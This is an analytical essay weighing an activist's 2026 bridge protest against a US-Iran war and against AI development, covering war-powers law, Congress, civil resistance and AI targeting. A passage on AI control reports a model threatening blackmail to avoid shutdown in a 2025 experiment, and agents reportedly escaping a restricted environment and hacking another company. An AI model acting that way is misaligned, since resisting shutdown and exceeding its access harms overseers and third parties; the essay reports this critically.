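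Reichstadter accepted part of the case for the war. He told Fox News that a nuclear-armed Iran would be a threat to the world, and that Iran's government was autocratic and had committed atrocities against its own people. But he thought no state, including the United States, should have nuclear weapons. He saw little difference between Iran and a more stable country having them, because Iran's rulers seemed no more willing than others to destroy the world. This argument is weak because an unstable state could lose control of its weapons, whatever its leaders intended. In the published interview, he offered no alternative to war for keeping Iran from building a bomb.

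The phrase "mass murder" is based mainly on the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day. Reichstadter's figure of hundreds of dead schoolchildren is too high, since the usual count is about 175 people in total. In early April DW reported that, according to US news outlets, military investigators had found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school by mistake. A mistaken strike is not murder in the ordinary legal sense, but it can still be unlawful if its planners failed to take proper precautions. More than 100 US experts in international law signed an open letter warning of "potential war crimes" in Iran. They cited strikes on schools, health facilities and homes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remark that the US does not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

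Reichstadter probably did not object to the war mainly on legal grounds, since he would not promise to stop protesting even if Congress approved it. But his legal argument is the easiest part of his case to check.

### Whether the war was legal

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Congress had not authorised this one. Presidents have long claimed that they can order some military action as commander in chief. The White House (2026) relied on that claim in its 2 March report to Congress. Trump wrote that the threat from Iran had become "untenable" after diplomacy failed. He said the strikes protected US forces and territory, kept shipping moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and defended allies including Israel. He did not describe an imminent Iranian attack that the strikes had prevented.

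International law is a separate problem. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but a general long-term threat is usually not enough. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a legal memo named after the US operation, addresses this by treating the February strikes as the latest round of a conflict already under way. It also says Israel had asked for help. The memo came out on 21 April, almost two months into the war. *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), published on the legal website Just Security, calls the delay unusual.

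The most exact test is the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president may keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them in. A 60-day limit runs from the day he reports or the day the report is due, whichever comes first, according to the official text published by govinfo. He must then stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies in writing that he needs the time to withdraw the troops safely.

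The strikes began on 28 February, and Trump's report is dated 2 March, the day it was due. Counted from that date, the 60-day limit ran out on 1 May, the day Reichstadter climbed the bridge. This may have been a coincidence, because none of his quoted statements mentions the deadline.

### "The hostilities have terminated"

In a letter to Congress on 1 May, Trump (2026) wrote that he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since, and that the hostilities "have terminated". He did not ask Congress for more time or certify that he needed the extra 30 days. The day before the letter, Hegseth had made a slightly different argument, telling senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US was "not at war", according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution*.

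They had a point, since the bombing of Iran had mostly stopped more than three weeks before the protest. But the navy was blockading Iranian ports, and the US still had more than 50,000 troops in the Middle East, as CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reported. Hegseth had said the military was ready to resume attacks "at the push of a button".

The dispute is over the meaning of "hostilities", which the 1973 law does not define. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) sets out two competing readings. The House committee that handled the bill chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict", and explained in its report that the word included a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. Since 1975, the executive branch has preferred a narrower definition,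 under which US units must be actively exchanging fire with hostile forces.

A blockade easily meets the committee's definition. US courts and the Pentagon treat a blockade as an act of war, and the Kennedy administration called its 1962 blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" to avoid that implication. Trump's argument probably fails under the narrower definition too, though that definition is more favourable to him. On 19 April a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. The administration could answer that this was not an exchange because only one side fired, but on 4 May US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six military speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Trump's statement that there had been no exchange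 of fire was therefore probably wrong when he wrote it, and certainly out of date three days later.

Officials also contradicted the letter. The State Department's memo had described an ongoing armed conflict ten days earlier, and Trump told an audience in Florida on 1 May that "we're in a war". In a letter that Sen. Tim Kaine's office (2026) published in June, 38 Democratic senators noted that the commander of US forces in the Middle East had testified that the armed conflict was continuing because of the blockade. They asked Trump to release the Justice Department's legal opinion on the matter.

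The best argument for the administration is that earlier presidents did similar things. Ronald Reagan treated clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own deadline. Bill Clinton kept bombing Kosovo past the deadline and argued that Congress had approved the operation by funding it. Barack Obama claimed that months of air strikes on Libya did not amount to hostilities. Trump went further and falsely told reporters that every other president had considered the law "totally unconstitutional". Just Security cites a 1980 Justice Department opinion that Congress may set a 60-day limit.

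These precedents show that presidents can get around the law, but they don't make doing so lawful. Reichstadter was probably right to call the war illegal, although no court had ruled on the question when he climbed the bridge. His case under the War Powers Resolution became stronger while he was on the arch, because the deadline passed and the two sides fired on each other again.

### What Congress did

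Democrats forced vote after vote on ending the war. These were the main ones, with votes in favour first:

| Date in 2026 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 212–219, failed | 47–53, failed |
| 15–16 April | 213–214, failed | 47–52, failed |
| 30 April | No vote | 47–50, failed |
| May | No vote | 49–50, failed |
| June | Passed | 50–48, passed |
| 23 July | 214–208, passed | 47–49, failed |
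| 30 July | No vote | 49–50, failed |
| 24 September | No vote | 49–50, failed |
| 19 November | Already passed | 48–51, failed |

Republican opposition to the war grew slowly. Rand Paul was the only Republican senator to support the first resolution, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US House Again Rejects Democratic Attempt to Limit Iran War* (2026) reported that the House came within one vote of passing a resolution in April, but Republican leaders kept enough votes to defeat it. Susan Collins joined Paul on 30 April, the day before the climb. Lisa Murkowski followed in May, in a vote that States Newsroom (2026) described as the first test of Senate Republicans after the deadline.

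On 23 June, those three and a fourth Republican, Bill Cassidy, helped pass a resolution that the House had adopted earlier that month. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) notes that two other Republicans missed the vote, and the White House blamed their absence for the result.

Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that the two chambers had never before both passed such a resolution under the 1973 law. However, in 2019 both passed one on US involvement in Yemen, which Trump vetoed. He could not veto the June measure because it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president.

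But he could ignore it. The 1973 law, as published on govinfo, requires the president to remove forces from unauthorised hostilities "if the Congress so directs by concurrent resolution". In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot bind the executive this way without giving the president a chance to sign or veto the measure. Most lawyers conclude that Congress now needs two thirds of each chamber to stop a war that the president wants to continue. Just Security points out that this reverses the original design, in which a president needed a majority in Congress to start a war.

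The White House dismissed the June resolution as having "no significance" and said there were no hostilities left to end. In July Trump declared the ceasefire over. When the House voted against the war a second time, US air strikes were continuing and 18 American service members had died, according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Senate's attempt failed that day and again a week later, by a single vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP blocks push to limit Trump's war powers* (2026). In September the Senate measure gained a new Republican supporter, Thom Tillis, but still fell one vote short, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

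The Republicans then lost the November midterm elections, but Senate support for a war powers measure fell slightly. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that only three Republicans backed the next attempt. The war was still going on in late November, when Anderson (2026) explained in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* why the election would not end it quickly. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but they will need Republican votes to override a veto or get past a Senate filibuster.

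Reichstadter had blamed the war partly on Congress for refusing to use its power, which was a fair criticism in May. Within eight weeks, majorities in both chambers had told Trump to stop, but he resumed the bombing anyway. That Congress failed to stop him even when it tried somewhat supports Reichstadter's view that Americans could not leave the matter to their representatives.

### The theory of power behind his appeal

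Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that Americans could end the war "today" if they withdrew their support and cooperation from the government. The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp started from the fact that rulers need other people to collect taxes, run the railways, write the orders and arrest dissenters. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and they can stop. If enough of them stop, and keep refusing when the government punishes them, the ruler's power disappears.

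Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, boycotts and the refusal of military service. Reichstadter used one of them in 2003, when he refused to deploy to Iraq and the Marines lost his labour. The bridge protest briefly obstructed traffic but took away almost nothing that the government needed to fight Iran. Under Sharp's theory, its value depended on whether other people would follow with actions that took away more.

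One objection to Sharp's theory is that rulers depend on some people more than others. A government at war needs its pilots, weapons makers and lenders much more than it needs most of the public, and it may be able to replace people who refuse. If a million office workers had stayed home for a day, the blockade of Iran would have continued. The theory still works in such cases, but the people who refuse have to be ones the government needs and cannot easily replace, and they have to keep refusing.

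In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mainly to size. Far more people are able and willing to join a strike than an armed group, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, against about 50,000 for a violent one. Police and soldiers are also more likely to have friends and relatives in a large crowd, and may then refuse orders.

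These figures are less encouraging for a lone protester than they look. Chenoweth and Stephan counted only campaigns that had attracted at least 1,000 people, so their failures exclude the many that never grew that large. Nonviolent movements may also be more common where a government is already weak, which would make the method look more effective than it is. The data cover attempts to change who rules, so they are relevant to Reichstadter's demand to remove the administration but offer little direct evidence about ending a war.

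Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the campaign's peak. Activists turned this into the "3.5% rule", which in the United States would mean about 12 million people. Organisers put attendance at the October 2025 "No Kings" protests against Trump at nearly seven million, or about 2% of the population, and most of those people went home the same day.

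In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two campaigns that passed the 3.5% threshold and still failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014. More than 6% of Bahrain's people took part, but the monarchy kept the loyalty of its security forces and brought in troops from Saudi Arabia. Chenoweth also warned against treating 3.5% as a target. The figure describes past movements, most of which won with fewer people, and a movement could reach that number without the organisation that usually comes with it.

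Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns since 2010 succeeded only 8% of the time. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth suggested that newer movements relied too much on marches and too little on strikes, and that organising online made them easier for governments to watch.

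The research therefore supports Reichstadter's belief that mass refusal can bring down a government, though he overstated how reliably it does so. It gives much less support to the idea that one man's call could start it. Millions of people already opposed the war, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, which Zengerle cites, found that only one in four Americans thought it had been worth its costs. But opponents had no way of knowing that others would strike too. Unions, churches and political parties have usually provided that assurance, and Reichstadter had only a phone and no such organisation behind him.

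Success could also come through impeachment, a more ordinary process than the fall of a "regime" suggests. In South Korea, about six weeks of enormous demonstrations led parliament to impeach President Park Geun-hye in 2016, and the constitutional court removed her the following year. A mass movement in the United States would most plausibly also work through the legislature, but removing a president requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

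### AI in the selection of targets

Reichstadter did not present AI's use in Iran as a main reason for his protest. His written statement on AI from the bridge concerned human extinction, and he told Fox News that he feared an AI race could lead to war. He connected AI to the Iran war when Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! asked him about it at the end of their interview. He answered that AI was already a weapon of war and also a tool for surveilling and controlling society, "which makes war possible and makes resistance more difficult." If he is right about surveillance, AI could make it harder to end the war through resistance, as he was trying to do.

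The main system US forces used in Iran was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage with software. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Palantir took over the work. The system now combines data from many sources and recommends military actions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It gained access to Anthropic's Claude in late 2024.

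The US struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Three people familiar with Maven said it helped the military find and prioritize targets, according to a Washington Post report carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the military was reportedly using AI to locate targets and assess whether attacking them was legal. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Claude was used for tasks including intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

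These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and some coverage claimed more than the sources had said. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that many commentators wrongly treated Claude as the main driver of targeting, when it was one component of Maven. It also argues that Maven itself is not best understood as an "AI targeting system". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that armed forces in several countries already use AI in targeting, and that the scale and pace of its use in Iran were new.

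AI probably increased the pace of the strikes. Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without it. This gives some support to Reichstadter's claim that AI makes war possible, but only for a war of rapid, heavy strikes. The US fought large air campaigns long before it had such software, and a naval blockade does not obviously need it.

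It is less clear what people decided. The published accounts describe Maven's output as recommendations or suggestions, which implies that officers chose whether to act on them. Pentagon policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, though Maven is a planning system, not a weapon. Neither the accounts nor the policy shows how carefully anyone checked the recommendations. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate makes it reasonable to ask how much attention each target got, though it could have been more than 86 seconds, since many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

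Defense One (2026) reported that the strike on the Minab school deepened questions about AI, partly because a Pentagon programmer had told a local news site that a Claude-based system was part of many "core operational decisions". Defense One considered this a misleading picture of Claude's role. Reporting from the first weeks of the war did not show that Maven or Claude selected the school. An error in older intelligence could have caused the strike without any AI, or a fast AI system could have passed such an error along before anyone noticed it. Without the military's full findings, blaming AI for the deaths would be a guess.

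Reichstadter's demands would also have done little about this use of AI. He asked governments to ban artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The military did not need either one to choose targets in Iran, so a government could accept the ban in full and keep using Maven.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the war began, Anthropic, the company Reichstadter had held a hunger strike outside in September 2025, was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million defence contract in July 2025 that included classified work. It wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. The Pentagon told the company to lift its limits by a Friday deadline or lose the contract.

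The talks failed. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, though Futurism's *Killer Claude* notes that he also gave them six months to phase it out. Hours later, the US attacked Iran with Claude still running inside Maven. The military had integrated Claude so deeply that replacing it would take months.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have prevented what Claude did in Iran. The limit on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a model that suggests targets for officers to approve, and the limit on domestic surveillance does not cover spying on Iran. Anthropic was not refusing to take part in the war, and nothing in the published terms of the dispute suggests that it opposed the war. But its limit on domestic surveillance addressed the same danger that Reichstadter described to Democracy Now!

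The dispute is also a small test of non-cooperation. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, and so did Elon Musk's xAI, Fortune reported. In 2018, Google's employees got their company out of Project Maven, and Palantir took its place. In both cases, refusing caused the military real difficulty but did not deprive it of AI, because another supplier was willing to step in.

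## The demand to stop AI development

Reichstadter considered the endpoint of AI development a greater threat than either the fighting or an Iranian bomb, Fox News reported, though many headlines called him an anti-war protester. News outlets were least consistent in describing his demand to stop AI development.

### What he asked for

In his longer statement from the arch, he asked for a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence. He also posted the phrase "Stop AI" from there, which is a slogan and the name of the group he helped to start. Taken literally, the phrase would cover even spam filters and satellite navigation. FOX 5 DC listed a global ban on AI among his conditions for leaving, which is similarly broader than the ban he requested in his statement. Democracy Now! introduced his protest with a mention of AI systems that the US military had used to select targets, which could suggest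 that he mainly wanted AI out of warfare, but he discussed targeting only when Amy Goodman asked him about it afterwards.

He later described this part of the protest more softly, telling Democracy Now! that his first post had contained two aims, ending the war and removing the administration, along with "an urgent warning to our society" about AI. The warning is consistent with his call for a ban, since he thinks the danger requires one. In his published statements from the bridge, he did not explain who would enforce a ban or what would happen to existing AI systems.

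Stop AI answers both questions in a written proposal, which is undated but seems to come from early 2025, when Reichstadter was still one of the group's leaders. Stop AI wants governments to end all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones, and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. Any model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, counts as general-purpose. By that standard, a government would have had to destroy the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which is much more than most people would expect from a ban on superintelligence.

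The proposal also limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. The first limit is 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly what GPT-4 took. The group then wants to lower it to 10<sup>12</sup> for anything that uses a neural network, the type of software behind nearly all modern AI. The second number looks like a mistake, because the group compares it with the speed of the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which is measured in operations per second, whereas the proposed limit is a total. A good laptop can perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations in about a second. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, needed several hundred thousand times as many to train. The limit would therefore outlaw almost every neural network in use, although the group says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI.

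Reichstadter may not have endorsed these details, and he did not repeat them on the bridge. Stop AI's public statements are usually simpler too. In November 2025, its interim leader, Matthew Hall, described the goal as a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*). In another text, Stop AI demands an end to every project working towards AGI, including the shutdown of OpenAI.

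### The Sanders event

On the evening of Wednesday 29 April, less than two days before the climb, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion at the Capitol on the dangers of AI. Reichstadter said the event had brought him to Washington, and Washingtonian reported that he attended. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) dates the event to 30 April, probably because it was already Thursday morning in Beijing, where two of the speakers were. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which includes a transcript, gives the date as Friday 30 April, although 30 April was a Thursday.

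The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, Responsible Statecraft reported. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke for the American side. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, joined by video.

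Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Tegmark thought the risk of ending civilisation was "a lot higher than 20%" if development continued without regulation. Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted. Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no number. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought the warnings were not overstated, but in the transcript Sanders asks Xue something else, namely whether countries have cooperated effectively on AI. (Xue's answer was that they had tried, but not enough.)

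The speakers disagreed about what to expect from AI and what to do about it. Zeng told Krueger that a superintelligence might turn out to be extremely altruistic, particularly if people first learned to treat other species better. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug companies and sandwich shops must. Xue rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China and suggested that they develop safety standards together.

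That last suggestion drew most of the criticism. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described the event as a break with the bipartisan view that AI is a contest with China. Before it began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen also objected. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). A Washington Post editorial afterwards called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

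Reichstadter made nearly the opposite complaint, telling Democracy Now! that it was great Sanders had held the discussion, but that AI was an emergency, which "means more than talks, and it means action."

### His argument

Reichstadter never set out his case for a ban in one place. Put together from his posts and interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that far outperform people at everything.
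2. Nobody can show that such systems would stay under human control.
3. A point of no return may be close.
4. Talks between governments are therefore too slow, and the public has to act.

#### What the companies are trying to build

Reichstadter told Fox News from the arch that the companies' "core mission" was to create systems that "vastly outperform human cognitive capabilities in every respect", not to build chatbots or help people with homework.

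The companies have said much the same. OpenAI's stated purpose is to safely build AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April 2026 that AI companies were "deadly serious" about building machines that would outperform humans at everything. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might already be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Elon Musk's AI business now operates through companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

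Futurism's coverage of Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike cited experts who regard talk of a race to AGI as a calculated way to keep investors, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. There is surely some salesmanship in it, but according to Sanders, four companies were expected to spend almost $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which suggests that they are serious. Reichstadter's phrase "in every respect" slightly overstates OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work, but he otherwise described the companies' aim accurately. It is harder to say what would happen if they achieved it.

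#### Whether anyone could control it

Today's AI systems learn how to act from huge amounts of data, not from rules written by their developers. Krueger told the Sanders panel that researchers therefore cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, or look inside it afterwards to check whether they succeeded. He had recently asked a workshop full of specialists whether anyone thought the problem of looking inside was solved, and nobody raised a hand. Tegmark said he had given up his own research on that problem because companies were much closer to building something uncontrollable than researchers were to understanding it.

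An AI system with the wrong goal might also resist correction, because it could not achieve that goal if switched off. Tegmark illustrated this with an experiment in which a model learned that it was about to be shut down, found emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Anthropic published this experiment in 2025 and got similar results from several companies' models. Anthropic had invented the company and emails in the scenario, and had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. The experiment shows that models can behave this way without being told to, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

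Evidence from ordinary use came after the climb. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a restricted environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the leading developers, counts hundreds of agents and alleges that OpenAI took days to notice. Sanders's office counts more than 1,000 agents and nearly two weeks. The plaintiffs and Sanders's office both want to stop the companies, so they have reason to describe the incident at its worst, but ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report, also says OpenAI's system carried out the hack on its own. The plaintiffs also list later incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare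 database and a false report that an AI model sent to Philadelphia police.

These incidents make it hard to argue that loss of control is only theoretical. But they fall well short of extinction, and in each case people found out what had happened and could still respond. An optimist could treat them as failures that engineers learn from, as they have learned from air crashes. Krueger worries that people would not get a second try with a much more capable system.

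Estimates of the danger are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are personal judgements and often measure different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but that could include an engineered pandemic or a dictatorship as well as AI escaping control. Krueger told the panel that surveys show most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest such survey, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, put the share at between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question. Even so, it is unusual for four in ten researchers in a field to see such a risk, and Reichstadter was right that his fear is common among experts.

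Stop AI makes the stronger claim that no experiment can ever prove that an AGI will not one day want something that leads to human extinction. Zeng said something similar about mathematical proof, citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results show that no general method can check every possible program, but they do not rule out checking a particular one, so they give Zeng less support than he suggested. No technology meets the standard of being proven safe forever. Aircraft makers have to show that a crash is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. AI companies cannot yet show that an AGI would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

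#### How close a point of no return is

Reichstadter has been warning of a point of no return since at least September 2025, when he wrote that the companies' race was "rapidly driving us" towards one. Speaking from the bridge, he meant a moment after which society could no longer avoid the catastrophic effects of AI. Stop AI defines it more exactly as the point when AI can invent new AI on its own, better than the best human researcher can. Each generation could then build a more capable one faster than people could follow, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, until nobody could turn the result off.

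Krueger told the Sanders panel that the leading companies were already using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate the rest of their research. He thought they might reach superintelligence within a couple of years, though about five was more likely, and he would be surprised if it took 20.

Other forecasters disagree. In 2025 Futurism reported that policy and technology scholars thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came, and the researcher Ege Erdil argued for similarly long timelines on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that April. Such forecasts are harder to defend after the progress of 2026. Google DeepMind had already published a paper in 2025 that considered AGI plausible by 2030, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund notes in its complaint. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, in a forecast that Stop AI's proposal quotes.

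Even the short forecasts do not show that there is a point of no return. An AI system that surpassed human researchers would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, all of which could slow the process down. People would still own the data centres, at least at first. The argument also depends on the claim that things would move too fast for anyone to react, or that the systems would conceal what they were doing. Both are plausible, but neither follows from AI becoming very good at research.

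Stop AI has also given this warning before. The group wrote in its proposal that recursive self-improvement could start "any moment now", and well over a year later Reichstadter was still describing the danger as imminent. The group responds that wrongly predicting a short timeline does little harm, whereas wrongly predicting a long one could be fatal. This is a fair argument for preparing early but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because a ban would also give up whatever good the technology might do, such as new medicines, and that loss would grow every year the predicted disaster failed to arrive.

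#### Whether talks are too slow

Governments had done little by the time of the climb. Krueger said they had done "essentially nothing" in the three years since leading experts began issuing loud public warnings. Xue called international efforts fragmented and said technology moved faster than the people trying to govern it. Sanders pointed to the nuclear agreements of the Cold War as a hopeful precedent. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, nine years after negotiations began, and that is too long if Krueger's forecast is roughly right.

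However, it is hard to see how a global ban could come about without talks. Americans who withdrew their cooperation might force their own government to stop AI development, but they could not force China's to. Stop AI admits this problem and plans to win in the United States first, then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. "We have faith that they will want what we want," it writes. That is a weak plan for the hardest part of the job, given how the Chinese government treats dissent.

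The heads of the AI companies have said that an agreement is what is missing. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an early 2026 press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries paused as well, and that Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. It is easy to promise restraint on a condition that nobody expects to be met. But if they meant it, Krueger's point is strong, because as far as he could tell the US government had never asked China for an agreement.

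Reichstadter's conclusion makes most sense as a demand for pressure on governments to negotiate quickly. During the 2025 hunger strike, he had asked Anthropic to help bring about an international agreement. His conclusion would be wrong if it meant that action could replace talks.

#### Why permanent

If all four steps were right, they would justify stopping now, but not a permanent ban. Many people who want a halt leave room for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's poll, which accompanied its October 2025 call for a prohibition, found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Even *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a call to protest published under the name of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies its prediction that everyone would die only to AI built with "anything remotely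 like current techniques".

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticized the conditional ban by asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. As Marketing AI Institute explains his argument, such a ban would require some approved institution to build what it prohibits. Reichstadter could accept the premise. If nobody can test a superintelligence safely, and the first failure might leave no chance to try again, a permanent ban is at least more consistent than a temporary one. But it depends on a prediction about what science will never achieve, and he has offered little evidence for that prediction.

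### Whether nuclear rivals would attack

In the Fox News interview, Reichstadter made a separate argument that could hold even if the companies never lost control of their AI. He asked what China, Russia or another nuclear state would do if it feared the United States was about to develop a technology that would make its nuclear weapons obsolete. "They'll be incentivized to stop it by any means necessary," he said.

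Several people with much more influence in Washington had already started from nearly the same idea. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no major power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. It would spy on the rival's projects, then sabotage them with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb the data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

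Reichstadter sees the likelihood of an attack as a reason to stop building the technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat can keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing ahead. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection. They also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could easily verify that a rival had stopped.

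Their critics mostly doubt that the threat would be reliable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a similar case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and largely hidden, so a rival would struggle to know when to strike. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because its owner could rebuild it somewhere safer.

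This criticism can be used for or against Reichstadter's argument. A government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is might never act, or might panic and act on a false alarm.

It is also uncertain whether AI could make nuclear weapons obsolete. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that it probably could not. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher almost simultaneously, or shoot down nearly every missile that survived. AI might help with the search but would not remove the physical difficulties. Governments have been wrong about such things before, however, and Reichstadter's argument requires only that a rival government believe AI could make nuclear weapons obsolete.

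States sometimes attack to stop a dangerous technology. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, but decided against it. An open attack on data centres in the United States would be far riskier than any of these, because the attacker could expect a devastating response as long as the American arsenal still worked.

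Reichstadter was therefore probably right that rivals would try to prevent a decisive American lead, but he probably exaggerated in suggesting that they would do anything to prevent it. Espionage and cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes, although either could escalate. His remedy is also incomplete, because an American ban would reassure China and Russia only if they could verify it.

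### Where a halt stands in late 2026

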